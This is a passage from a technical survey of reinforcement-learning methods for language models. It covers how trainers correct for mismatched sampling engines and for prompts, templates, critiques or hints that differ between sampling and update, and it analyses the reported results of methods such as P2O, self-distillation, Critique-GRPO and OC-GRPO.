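Their method caps the weight at a level that depends on the token's probability $p$ under the training engine. The same disagreement moves the ratio by different amounts for likely and unlikely tokens. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines' log-odds for a token, then

$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}.$$

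A log-odds difference of 1 gives a ratio of 1.02 when $p$ is 0.99 and 2.55 when $p$ is 0.1. A fixed cap of 2 therefore acts almost entirely on unlikely tokens, even if the engines disagree just as much about likely ones. Yu and colleagues instead cap $e^{\varepsilon_t}$, which caps the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$. With their setting of $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 3.07 for the unlikely token and 1.02 for the likely one. They found that the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly changed with the token's probability, which supports using one threshold for all tokens. A hint does not shift the log-odds this evenly, because it changes the probabilities of particular tokens for particular reasons.

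Ratios above 1 produced 99.96% of the variance of the weights in one trained model, so they limit only those ratios. When they also raised the smallest weights in another test, average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 34.8% to 6.0%. Raising small weights cannot be the whole cause, because training without any correction raises them even more, by giving every token a weight of 1, and it scored 31.0%. A truncation cap of 1.13 reduced accuracy almost as much, to 8.9%, so limits that are too tight can do more damage than the mismatch they are meant to correct.

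### Why the mismatch weight stays outside the clip

The mismatch and drift ratios multiply to a single ratio, with the current policy in the training engine over the old policy in the generation engine:

$$k_t\,\rho_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A trainer could clip this merged ratio directly and avoid computing the old probabilities a second time, but the clip would then act on the whole product instead of the drift ratio alone. Suppose a token has a negative advantage and a mismatch ratio of 0.5. With separate ratios, the drift ratio starts at 1, so the token keeps its gradient at half weight. The merged ratio starts at 0.5, below the usual lower limit of 0.8, so the clip removes the gradient before the policy has changed.

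*QaRL* (2026) traces the separate weight to Decoupled PPO, a 2022 method that distinguishes the policy that collected the data from the policy the clip uses as its reference. The training library verl implements this with three policies: the one that generated the text, the clip's reference, and the one being updated. The weight accounts for which policy generated the samples, and the clip limits how far each batch can move the policy being updated.

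The VeXact experiments tested both ways of computing the ratio in GRPO. With VeXact, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its training reward around 0.93. With vLLM and a merged ratio, the reward fell to about 0.4. With vLLM and no mismatch weight, it fell to a similar level, partly recovered and then collapsed to almost zero. The run that came closest to VeXact used a truncated mismatch weight outside the clip and dropped whole responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. A related rule worked better with the mismatch ratio than with the merged ratio.

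Even with a correct ratio, the training engine's gradient is not fully reliable for the generation engine. In the first ten steps with a merged ratio, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantages, whereas with VeXact all of them moved in the right direction.

In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also merged the ratios and found that the extreme values eventually grew out of control over 1,840 training steps. Their scores, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with 32 answers per problem, are less clear-cut.

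| Ratio | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Drift only (GRPO) | 35.8% | 66.2% |
| Merged, whole response | 34.8% | 64.1% |
| Separate and masked, whole response | 35.5% | not tested |
| Separate and masked, per token | 36.4% | 65.3% |
| Merged with added noise, per token | 37.9% | not tested |
| Merged with added noise, whole response | 36.8% | 67.5% |

Merging did worst on both models, but on Qwen3-4B, ignoring the mismatch worked better than either ordinary way of correcting it. On the smaller model, the merged runs were steadier late in training than those using GRPO or the whole-response mask, which both had gradient spikes and a collapse in reward.

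Ye and colleagues' own method, which also merges the ratios, gave the best results. It adds small amounts of learned noise to the model's internal activations when computing the numerator, which makes the policy less sensitive to small disturbances and keeps the ratio closer to 1. Ye and colleagues object that separate limits can discard harmless tokens. For example, a token with a mismatch ratio of 2.5 and a drift ratio of 0.4 has a merged ratio of 1, so the current policy gives it the same probability that the generation engine did. A mask that limits the mismatch ratio to 2 still drops this token.

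A merged ratio can therefore work if something keeps it near 1. Nothing keeps it there after a change of prompt, because the template or hint is meant to change the probabilities. The context ratio then replaces the mismatch ratio, and the argument for leaving it outside the clip is stronger. In the two-response example, clipping the cross-prompt ratio gave a gradient of zero when B was the better answer. Using the context ratio as a separate weight gives the correct gradient, −0.08, at the first step.

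### P2O's evolving templates

The documentation for verl's *Rollout Correction* recommends these tools whenever the data come from a different distribution than the one being trained. A change of prompt formally qualifies, but it differs from an engine mismatch in purpose as well as size. People training a model hope it will learn the effect of the template, but they don't want it to learn the generation engine's rounding errors.

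P2O alternates between training the model and improving the prompts for problems the model finds hard. A problem counts as hard if at most one of six attempts succeeds. After each pass through the training data, a prompt optimiser called GEPA searches for templates that help with the hard problems:

1. It tries a template on a small batch of hard problems and collects the errors.
2. A language model reads the errors and proposes a revised template.
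3. If the revision does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate set of hard problems.
4. GEPA discards any template that another matches or beats on every problem in that set.

Either the policy as it was before training or a stronger model, Kimi-K2, writes the revisions. The final set usually has 15 to 25 templates of up to 2,048 tokens each, which offer general strategies and facts rather than guidance specific to one problem. In the next pass, the policy attempts each hard problem with these templates and every other problem without them. If at least two of the six attempts at a hard problem succeed, the problem leaves the hard set and the policy next attempts it without a template.

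In one problem, the model had to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without a template, it used a poor arrangement and answered $1+\sqrt2$. With a template that included an instruction to consider the corners of regular polyhedra and a constant for the regular tetrahedron, it reached the correct answer, $1+\sqrt6/2$.

The templates helped less on most problems. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 1,980 of 5,000 training problems counted as hard during the first pass. By the end of that pass, the model solved them 47.7% of the time without a template and 53.0% of the time with one. On the 559 problems where six new attempts without a template all failed, attempts with a template succeeded 14.0% of the time. That figure overstates the benefit, because six more attempts without a template would also have had some successes.

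For the update, P2O removes the template and computes each token's probability on the bare question. The gradient for a hard problem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid g)}\Bigl[A(y)\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

Without the factor $m_t$, this is the uncorrected update-prompt method. The *Context Ratio Mask* sets $m_t$ to 1 if the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two prompts is between 0.01 and 10, and to 0 otherwise. IcePop multiplies each token it keeps by its ratio, but P2O gives every token it keeps full weight. P2O therefore uses the ratio only to choose which tokens to learn from and does not correct the average gradient. In the two-response example, the ratios 0.222 and 8 are both within the bounds, so the mask leaves the uncorrected gradient of −0.045 unchanged.

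The bounds are lopsided, so their effect depends on which prompt is in the numerator. With the bare question in the numerator, as in the context ratio, the mask drops tokens that the template made more than 100 times as likely or less than a tenth as likely. With the prompts reversed, it would drop tokens that the template made more than ten times as likely, and keep those it made as little as a hundredth as likely. The first arrangement better suits tokens sampled with the template, because their context ratios average at most 1, so no more than a tenth of them can have ratios above 10. The share with ratios close to zero has no such limit, so a mask meant to keep most tokens needs more room on the low side.

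### How wide the bounds need to be

P2O varied the bounds with Qwen3-8B, using templates the model wrote itself. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, evaluated without templates.

| Bounds on the ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 58.3% |
| 0.05 to 5 | 63.1% |
| 0.01 to 10 | 64.0% |
| 0.005 to 50 | 61.5% |
| No mask | 61.3% |

Plain GRPO scored 59.2% on the same data. The interval that GRPO uses for its clip therefore removed the benefit of the templates. That interval drops any token whose probability the template changed by more than about a fifth, and those tokens contain most of what the trainer wants to transfer. The best interval keeps even a token that the template made 100 times as likely, whereas the largest engine gaps in the 1.7-billion-parameter model were around a factor of 2.7.

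Tian and colleagues saw a similar pattern with old data: the narrow clip held back learning, and a much wider one led to a collapse. P2O's training reward also collapsed without the mask, abruptly and after matching the masked version's reward for most of training. The P2O paper attributes this collapse to an accumulation of extreme likelihood ratios. But P2O does not multiply its gradients by these ratios, so they cannot cause the kind of oversized update that a large importance weight does.

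A more likely cause is repeatedly suppressing tokens that are already rare on the bare question. In the two-response example, the uncorrected gradient pushes A down just as hard when A is already rare under $x$. If A keeps its probability of 0.9 under $g$, a lower bound of 0.01 on the context ratio removes A from the update once its probability under $x$ falls below 0.9%. The remaining gradient, from B, is then about −0.0004, so the suppression nearly stops. The developers did not test this explanation; one way would have been to mask only tokens with negative advantages.

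The mask did not help in every setting. The developers compared training with and without it on two sets of 5,000 problems, using two model sizes and two template sources.

| Training problems | Template writer | 4B, no mask | 4B, mask | 8B, no mask | 8B, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | Policy's initial version | 64.2% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| DeepMath | Kimi-K2 | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
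| DeepScaler | Policy's initial version | 62.4% | 64.7% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepScaler | Kimi-K2 | 65.2% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 63.3% |

The mask added between 2.4 and 3.4 points in all four comparisons at 8 billion parameters. At 4 billion, it helped in two comparisons and hurt in two, for an average gain of 0.1 points. The developers conclude that filtering helps only when the policy is strong enough to use the remaining signal.

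Another explanation is that training without the mask hurt the larger model more, so the mask had more room to help. The larger model scored lower than the smaller one in three of the four settings without the mask, which is unexpected for a stronger policy, and higher in three of the four with it. None of the unmasked scores is low enough to suggest a complete collapse, so either the tested checkpoints came from before the collapse or some runs avoided it.

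Differences of a few points should also be read with caution because the baseline varied by about as much. On the DeepScaler problems, plain GRPO with the smaller model scored 60.5% with six attempts per problem, 56.4% with eight and 57.0% with twelve. Extra attempts should not make training worse by four points, so some of this variation is probably unrelated to the number of attempts. The consistent gains at 8 billion parameters are better evidence for the mask than any single comparison. The two best intervals in the sweep scored too close together to show which is better.

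Masking individual tokens also leaves them in the context for later tokens. In the sphere problem, the model's answer mentioned the template and quoted a fact from it. Without the template, a word that introduces the quotation may have a ratio low enough to be masked. But the rest of the quotation is more predictable after that word, so its ratios may stay within the bounds. The model can then learn to continue text that it would be unlikely to start from the bare question. The LTE method for hinted problems avoids some of this by telling the model not to mention the hint.

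### Keeping the template in the update

The developers also tested the matched ratio, which keeps the template in the prompt during the update. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the DeepScaler problems with templates from Kimi-K2 and no mask.

| Prompt for the update on hard problems | Average accuracy without templates |
|---|---|
| Bare question | 65.2% |
| Template and question | 55.6% |
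| Plain GRPO, six attempts per problem | 60.5% |

They attribute the drop to the model learning to rely on the template's added text instead of learning to solve problems without it. This is the opposite of Scaf-GRPO's result, where keeping the hint worked better than removing it.

The amount of training without added text may explain the difference. Scaf-GRPO puts at most one hinted answer in a group of eight, and most groups get none. P2O uses templates for all six attempts at a hard problem, and in the DeepMath run described above, two fifths of the problems were hard after the first pass. If the update keeps the template, the model never trains directly on the bare versions of these problems. P2O also reuses its 15 to 25 templates across all the hard problems, whereas a hint applies to only one, so the model has more opportunity to rely on the same text.

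The two experiments also made different comparisons. Scaf-GRPO compared the matched ratio with a clipped cross-prompt ratio, which gives little weight to the tokens that the hint made much more likely. P2O's update gives these tokens full weight. The results are therefore compatible with a ranking in which uncorrected imitation transfers the most, the matched ratio less and the clipped cross-prompt ratio the least, but no experiment has compared all three on the same problems.

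The size of the harm from keeping the template is less certain than it looks from the table. GEPA's search uses about two extra attempts per problem, so the fairest baseline is GRPO with eight attempts. That baseline scored 56.4%, close to the 55.6% of the P2O version that kept the template. The comparison also comes from the setting where unmasked P2O did best. Still, the 9.6-point gap between the two P2O versions is much larger than the other differences between versions in that setting.

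P2O normally gives each of the six attempts its own template, drawn from those that did well on the test problems. Using a single template for the whole group lowered the score from 65.2% to 64.2%. The developers attribute the difference to the wider range of reasoning that several templates produce. Centring may also contribute, because it largely cancels any habit that a shared template gives to every response in the group. With several templates, habits from the better ones are more common in the successful responses, so the update reinforces them on the bare question. A one-point difference is too small to show that this happened.

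### Better templates, weaker models

Templates that raise accuracy during sampling do not necessarily produce a better model. Using the 4-billion-parameter model and the DeepMath problems, the developers compared the first set of templates written by Kimi-K2 with the first set written by the policy's initial version. Both sets came from the same policy parameters and hard problems, so they differed only in which model wrote the revisions.

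| | Templates by the policy's initial version | Templates by Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on hard problems, with the template | 16.2% | 24.4% |
| Accuracy with the best template | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Final accuracy on six benchmarks, without a template | 64.2% | 57.9% |

The developers think the reversal occurs because Kimi-K2's templates lead the policy to reasoning that it could not yet produce by itself. In their view, the resulting responses are further from its usual behaviour on the bare question, so training transfers a smaller share of the gain, while the policy's own templates stay closer to how it already reasons.

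This is plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy rather than distance. The context ratios, which P2O already computes for its mask, would have tested it directly. The theory also does not simply predict less transfer at greater distance. An exact correction would shrink the update as the two prompts moved apart, but P2O gives every unmasked token full weight, so the first updates should push the model towards a distant response at least as hard as towards a close one. If distance does harm here, it is more likely because the model learns to write steps that were justified only by the template, such as a constant that it has no reason to introduce on the bare question.

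The mask results do not fit the distance explanation well either. If Kimi-K2's templates produced more extreme ratios, masking the extreme tokens should have helped those runs most. Averaged over the four settings, the mask added 1.1 points with Kimi-K2's templates and 1.8 points with the policy's own. These results do not refute the explanation, because a per-token mask could miss a distance that builds up over many tokens.

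The reversal is also strongest in the setting the developers chose to examine. With the mask, the policy's own templates led by 4.5 points there and by 0.3 to 2.3 points in the other five comparisons. Without the mask, Kimi-K2's templates led by 2.8 points when the same 4-billion-parameter model trained on the DeepScaler problems. A stronger template writer therefore does not consistently produce either a better or a weaker model.

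*On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* also uses GEPA to find better prompts, but it transfers their benefit to the model through on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from its own responses to the update prompt. The model therefore isn't trained to imitate text it would write only with the evolved prompt. On HotpotQA, which tests questions that require facts from several documents, three cycles of this method with Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 points higher than GEPA alone and 22.5 points higher than GRPO. No experiment has compared this approach with P2O on the same task.

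## Learning a first answer from an answer revised after feedback

Song and colleagues have a model answer a question, ask a larger model to criticise the answer, and then have the first model try again. Each critique addresses a specific mistake, unlike P2O's templates, which give general advice that applies to many problems. Users will supply only the question, so the model should learn to write the revised answer on its first attempt. The update prompt $x$ is the question alone. The sampling prompt $g$ also contains the first answer and the critique, with an instruction to write a new solution that mentions neither.

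One of their tasks asks for the shortest path through a small grid with blocked cells. In one attempt, the model moved right, wrongly concluded that it could go no further and answered "infeasible". Given the critique that the cell below was open, the model revised its answer to a correct path. With ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid.

### One objective, several weights

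Song and colleagues write a whole family of updates as one objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid g)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,A(y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the revised answer, and $A(y)$ is its reward as an answer to the original question, minus a baseline. The trainer chooses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and treats the sampling distribution as fixed when computing the gradient.

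Setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the policy under $g$ gives the cross-prompt ratio. Applying this ratio to whole responses gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for first answers. Each first answer gets its own critique, so the revisions in a group are sampled under different prompts. The estimate is still unbiased if each ratio uses the prompt that produced its revision.

Setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the current policy under $x$ gives the update-prompt ratio. If the trainer also drops the baseline and rewards are 0 or 1, the result is *rejection sampling*, which trains only on correct revisions.

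CISPO is a compromise that limits the ratio to an interval around 1 and uses the result as a fixed weight. Unlike the PPO clip, it keeps every token's gradient. The lower limit raises the small weights of text that the critique made more likely, which brings the update closer to one with no correction.

### A good revision that was unlikely as a first answer

Suppose the model can give only two answers to a problem, one correct and one wrong, and it gives the correct one in 1 of 1,000 first attempts but half the time after a critique. The exact weights are 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for the correct revision and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for the wrong one. The table shows the expected gradient on the correct answer's logit under $x$.

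| Update | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, any fixed baseline | +0.001 |
| No weights, mean reward of revisions as baseline | +0.25 |
| No weights, mean reward of first answers as baseline | +0.50 |
| No weights, no baseline (rejection sampling) | +0.50 |

Song and colleagues prefer to leave out the weights because they expect the noise from weighting to do more harm than the bias from omitting them. In this example, the exactly weighted gradient has little noise. With raw rewards, its standard deviation is 0.001 for one revision, compared with 0.032 for one first answer in ordinary training, because the critique makes the rewarded answer common. But the gradient being estimated is tiny. An optimiser that rescales gradients could amplify it, but the gradients from easier problems in the same batch would still be much larger. Leaving out the weights helps here because it changes the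 objective from raising the success rate of first answers to copying revisions.

Real revisions are long, so noise matters too. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, Song and colleagues measured an average log probability ratio of 142 between the two prompts for a whole answer. The critique therefore typically made the revised text about $10^{62}$ times as likely, which corresponds to an exact weight of around $10^{-62}$. A batch would produce almost no update unless it contained a revision with a far larger weight. The average log ratio per token was only 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.55.

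These measurements also weaken the case for using token-level ratios in place of the exact weight. The first-order approximation that Song and colleagues cite requires the sum of the log ratios to be small, not just each one. When the sum is −142, the approximation gives a weight of −141, but the true weight is practically zero.

### Which turn sets the baseline

GRPO's usual baseline would be the mean reward of the revisions. This baseline fails when critiques work well, because many groups then contain only correct revisions and produce no update. In groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time when 90% of revisions are correct, and 92% of the time when 99% are. The model then learns almost nothing from its revisions, even if its first answers are still mostly wrong.

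Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first answers. A group of correct revisions then has positive advantages until the first answers are all correct too. They also consider subtracting the reward of the particular first answer that each revision replaced, but a single reward is usually a noisier baseline than a group mean. This baseline would also give no credit to a correct revision of a correct answer. In most of their runs, a correct first answer ends the episode, so on right-or-wrong tasks only wrong answers are revised and the baseline would always be zero.

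The next table compares two stages of training. Revisions succeed 90% of the time in both, while first answers succeed 10% of the time early on and 80% later.

| Baseline | Early: correct revision | Early: wrong revision | Early: average | Late: correct revision | Late: wrong revision | Late: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0 | +0.9 | +1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Mean of revisions | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
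| Mean of first answers | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Song and colleagues prove that the first-answer mean leaves the gradient unbiased, but the proof requires exact weights, and their final method uses no weights. Without them, a nonzero average advantage adds the imitation term from the two-response example. The strength of this term is the success rate of revisions minus that of first answers, which is 0.8 early in training and 0.1 late in training. The model therefore imitates its revisions strongly while feedback helps a lot, and less as its first answers catch up. If critiques made answers worse, the term would push the model away from its revisions.

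*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for a low baseline. Its theorem about AsymRE, the method that subtracts slightly less than the group mean, covers the unweighted update with a fixed sampling distribution and a separate parameter for every answer. If the baseline is below the samples' mean reward, training converges to a policy that is at least as good as the one that produced the samples and can still give several answers. If the baseline equals that mean, the final policy usually gives only one answer.

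Suppose 60% of revisions use a correct method A, 30% use a correct method B and 10% are wrong. With a baseline of 0.1, the mean reward of first answers early in training, the formula of Arnal and colleagues gives a final policy that uses A 67% of the time and B 33%. With a baseline of 0.9, the mean reward of the revisions, the final policy uses only A. A baseline set to the first-answer mean preserves less of B as first answers improve. When that mean reaches 0.85, the final policy uses A 95% of the time. In practice the revisions come from a model that changes at every step, so these figures show only the direction of the effect, not its size.

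*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* supports the group mean instead, but its argument depends on a KL penalty in the objective, which Song and colleagues set to zero.

### Scores on first answers

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The table gives scores for first answers, without feedback. Writing tasks are scored from 1 to 10, and the names in brackets refer to training sets.

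| Test | Untrained | GRPO, first answer only | GRPO, both answers | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% |
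| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 |

In the "both answers" column, GRPO trains each answer under the prompt that produced it, so the update on the revision uses the matched ratio. Self-distillation adds the uncorrected update under $x$ to this training, so comparing the last two columns nearly isolates the effect of that update.

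On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, the model trained with the matched ratio learned to use feedback but not to answer well without it. Its accuracy was 63.6% on revised answers and 35.2% on first answers. Self-distillation raised these to 89.6% and 80.2%. It also improved revised answers on every other test for which Song and colleagues report them, so training the model to give revised answers to the question alone did not damage its use of feedback.

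Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero, is an exception. There the matched ratio alone brought first answers to 95.0%, so nearly all of the skill carried over. On Shortest Path, the two GRPO scores are almost identical. A model that always answers "infeasible" would score about the same if about 38% of the test grids have no path.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller. The 3-point lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems.

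Some of the improvement must come from information the critic supplies. In one example, the learner added two numbers wrongly, and the critique included the correct sum, which then appeared in the revision. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse.

Their other method trains the model to predict the critique and never trains it to give a revised answer to the bare question. It beat self-distillation on five of the nine tests, tied on one and lost on three. A model can therefore learn from feedback without copying revisions, and sometimes scores higher that way.

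### What the ablations separate

Song and colleagues compared versions of self-distillation on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500.

| Weights | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mean of first answers | Best on both tests |
| None | Mean of revisions | Clearly lower |
| None, correct revisions only | None | Lower than both versions above |
| Token ratios with the PPO clip | Mean of first answers | Unstable |
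| Token ratios with CISPO limits | Mean of first answers | Unstable |

The effect of the baseline fits the theory, but it has two possible explanations. Using the mean reward of the first answers as the baseline means that groups with identical rewards can still contribute to the update, and it also adds imitation. Song and colleagues did not test setting the baseline to the mean of the revisions minus a constant, which would add imitation in every group. They also did not test skipping groups with identical rewards, which would show how much of the gain depends on those groups.

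Rejection sampling's results are harder to explain by what happens early in training, because its advantages of +1 for correct revisions and 0 for wrong ones are then close to the +0.9 and −0.1 that the first-answer mean gives. The two methods differ more later in training, when the first-answer mean gives correct revisions less weight on problems the model mostly solves and penalises wrong revisions heavily, while rejection sampling still gives correct revisions full weight.

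The theory gives less support for the instability with weights. The argument about noise concerns whole-response weights, but every run used token-level ratios. Both weighted versions also limited those ratios, which invalidates the proof that justifies the first-answer baseline. The instability could come from the ratios, the limits, the baseline or some combination.

Guide's training on hinted problems, for example, became stable only after its developers removed the clip from the cross-prompt ratio. Song and colleagues' ablations therefore support leaving out the weights in their setting, but they do not show that an unclipped token ratio would have failed.

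### Critique-GRPO: one revision among seven failures

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses revisions more sparingly. The model revises its answers only when every first answer to a question is wrong. The trainer then adds a few revisions to the group, choosing correct ones if there are any, and computes the mean reward over first answers and revisions together.

The best ratio Zhang and colleagues found was seven first answers to one revision. If all seven first answers fail and the revision is correct, the mean reward is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. These values are close to those obtained by subtracting the mean of the first answers alone, which is zero here. If the revision is also wrong, all eight rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under these rules, a single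 added revision never receives a negative advantage, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as penalising failed revisions.

The weight for a token in the revised answer depends only on $p$, the token's probability given the original question. The weight is $p/(p+0.1)$, as in LTE's implementation for hinted problems.

On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose in steps:

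| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 42.7% |
| With one randomly chosen revision | 43.3% |
| With correct revisions preferred | 44.0% |
| With reshaped weights as well | 47.1% |

Reshaping appears to matter most, but about 70% of its gain comes from one benchmark, the 2023 AMC competition. Accuracy there rose from 45.0% to 62.5%, which is seven more problems out of 40. In LTE, removing the same reshaping function did not hurt performance.

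The content of the critique mattered here too. Zhang and colleagues took questions that a trained model had failed in all four attempts and asked it to revise its answers. The model produced at least one correct revision on 7% of the questions when told only that its answers were wrong, and on 55% when given step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o.

Increasing the share of revisions in a group caused sudden rises in the randomness of the model's output and lowered its scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the shift in distribution. Song and colleagues trained on a revision of every failed first answer and found their unweighted version stable. The reshaping may explain the difference, because it concentrates the update on tokens that have low probability given the bare question, whereas the unweighted update weights all tokens in a revision equally.

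## Off-Context GRPO: correcting fully for the hint

Most of the methods described so far leave out part of the correction for the change of prompt, but Agrawal and colleagues argue for keeping all of it. Their method, OC-GRPO, samples answers with part of the reference solution in the prompt and updates the model on the bare problem, using each token's cross-prompt ratio in GRPO's clipped objective. On a problem without a hint, $g$ equals $x$ and the method is ordinary GRPO.

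Whole-response weights provably recover the gradient for the bare problem, by the same cancellation as in the two-response example. But OC-GRPO is designed for problems that the model almost never solves unaided, where that gradient is close to zero. If the model learns more from such problems with OC-GRPO than with GRPO, then either its gradient estimates are less noisy or the correction is incomplete.

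### A policy that works only with the hint

Agrawal and colleagues' case against the matched ratio starts from a toy example. A model solves a problem by a shortcut with probability $\theta$ and by a robust method otherwise. The shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while the robust method works with probability $\beta$ in both cases. The success rates are

$$J(\theta)=(1-\theta)\beta\ \text{ without the hint},\qquad J^{\text{guide}}(\theta)=\theta+(1-\theta)\beta\ \text{ with it}.$$

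Training with the hint in the prompt pushes $\theta$ to 1, and the model then always fails without the hint. Training on the bare problem pushes $\theta$ to 0.

The example assumes that the model takes the shortcut equally often under both prompts. But a language model can read the prompt, so it could learn to take the shortcut only when the hint is there. Hinted training would then neither help nor hurt performance on the problem without the hint.

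The example also leaves out the unhinted problems that matched-ratio methods usually include. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) puts the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt and trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems. With this mix, the toy objective becomes $2\beta+\theta(1-2\beta)$, so training favors the robust method whenever that method works more than half the time.

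Setlur, Wang and colleagues use a similar mixture in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), in a method called PrefixRL. The model continues from the opening of a correct solution that an earlier model found by repeated sampling, and the opening receives no gradient. They prove that any policy that maximises this mixed objective also maximises performance on the bare problems, assuming the model can represent a policy that always writes the correct solutions. The toy example doesn't meet this assumption, because no value of $\theta$ solves the bare problem every time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem applies only to policies that maximise the mixed objective and doesn't guarantee that each hinted update improves performance without the hint.

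In practice, much of the skill learned with a hint can carry over to problems without one. Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems that came with the opening of a solution, and accuracy also rose on problems without it, though more slowly when the openings were very long. They call this transfer *back-generalization*.

Qu and colleagues tested one explanation by telling the model not to restate or paraphrase the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with the hint but did worse without it. They infer that skills transfer when the model restates the hinted steps in its own words, because it then practises from points it could also reach without the hint.

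### How much credit a hinted success keeps

Let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the success rate with it. Agrawal and colleagues show that the exact whole-response weights average

$$\frac{p}{q}\ \text{ over hinted successes},\qquad \frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{ over hinted failures}.$$

Multiplying a response's frequency in the hinted samples by its weight gives its probability under $x$. These probabilities sum to $p$ over all correct responses. Correct responses make up a fraction $q$ of the hinted samples, so their average weight is $p/q$.

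With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.5$, the average weight is 0.002 for successes and 1.998 for failures, as in the earlier example of revised answers. Subtracting a baseline of $q$ gives successes an advantage of +0.5 and failures −0.5, so the weighted advantages average +0.001 and −0.999, respectively.

Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as assigning credit fairly. A response that copies a long hint gets a small weight because the model would rarely have written it without the hint. A successful response that hardly used the hint has a weight near 1 and keeps its credit. In their vector proof example, they expect a successful answer to be about as likely with the light hint as without it.

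That cannot be typical of the problems the method is meant for. If the weights of the successful rollouts average 0.002, at most one in 500 can have a weight of 1 or more. Even a short hint must make successful rollouts much more likely if it turns a nearly hopeless problem into a solvable one.

### A near-zero success rate leaves a near-zero gradient

Write $S_+$ for the average gradient of the log-probability under $x$ over correct responses that the model writes without the hint, and $S_-$ for the same average over wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues split the exactly corrected gradient into a part from successes and a part from failures:

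$$p(1-q)\,S_+\;-\;(1-p)\,q\,S_-.$$

They point out that the failure part remains when $p$ is close to zero, provided that $S_-$ is not zero. Its coefficient is indeed large, at 0.4995 in the example, compared with 0.0005 for the success part. But $S_-$ is itself tiny when almost every response is wrong. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own responses, so

$$p\,S_++(1-p)\,S_-=0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad (1-p)\,S_-=-p\,S_+.$$

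Substituting this into the split gives

$$p(1-q)\,S_++p\,q\,S_+=p\,S_+.$$

In the example, each part contributes $0.0005\,S_+$, for a total of $0.001\,S_+$. The total does not depend on the hinted success rate $q$, so a better hint does not increase the average gradient. If $p$ is zero, so is the gradient. *Off-Context GRPO* does not make this substitution, but the result agrees with its proof of unbiasedness, because $p\,S_+$ is the gradient of the success rate on the bare problem.

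Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the comparison less favourable to the hint. In groups of 16 with $p=0.001$, the average gradient is about $0.0039\,S_+$ for ordinary GRPO and about $0.0019\,S_+$ for hinted groups with exact weights and $q=0.5$. The unhinted average is larger because a single success among 15 failures gets a very large advantage. However, only 1.6% of unhinted groups contain a success, and the rest contribute no gradient.

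*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that no number of samples yields a signal when the success rate is exactly zero. A hint with exact weights can therefore help only when the rate is above zero but the sample is too small to include a success.

### What hinted sampling can still improve

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that replacing some unhinted attempts with hinted ones raises the chance of finding a success if and only if the hinted success rate is higher. At the rates above, eight unhinted and eight hinted attempts have a 99.6% chance of including at least one success, compared with 1.6% for 16 unhinted attempts.

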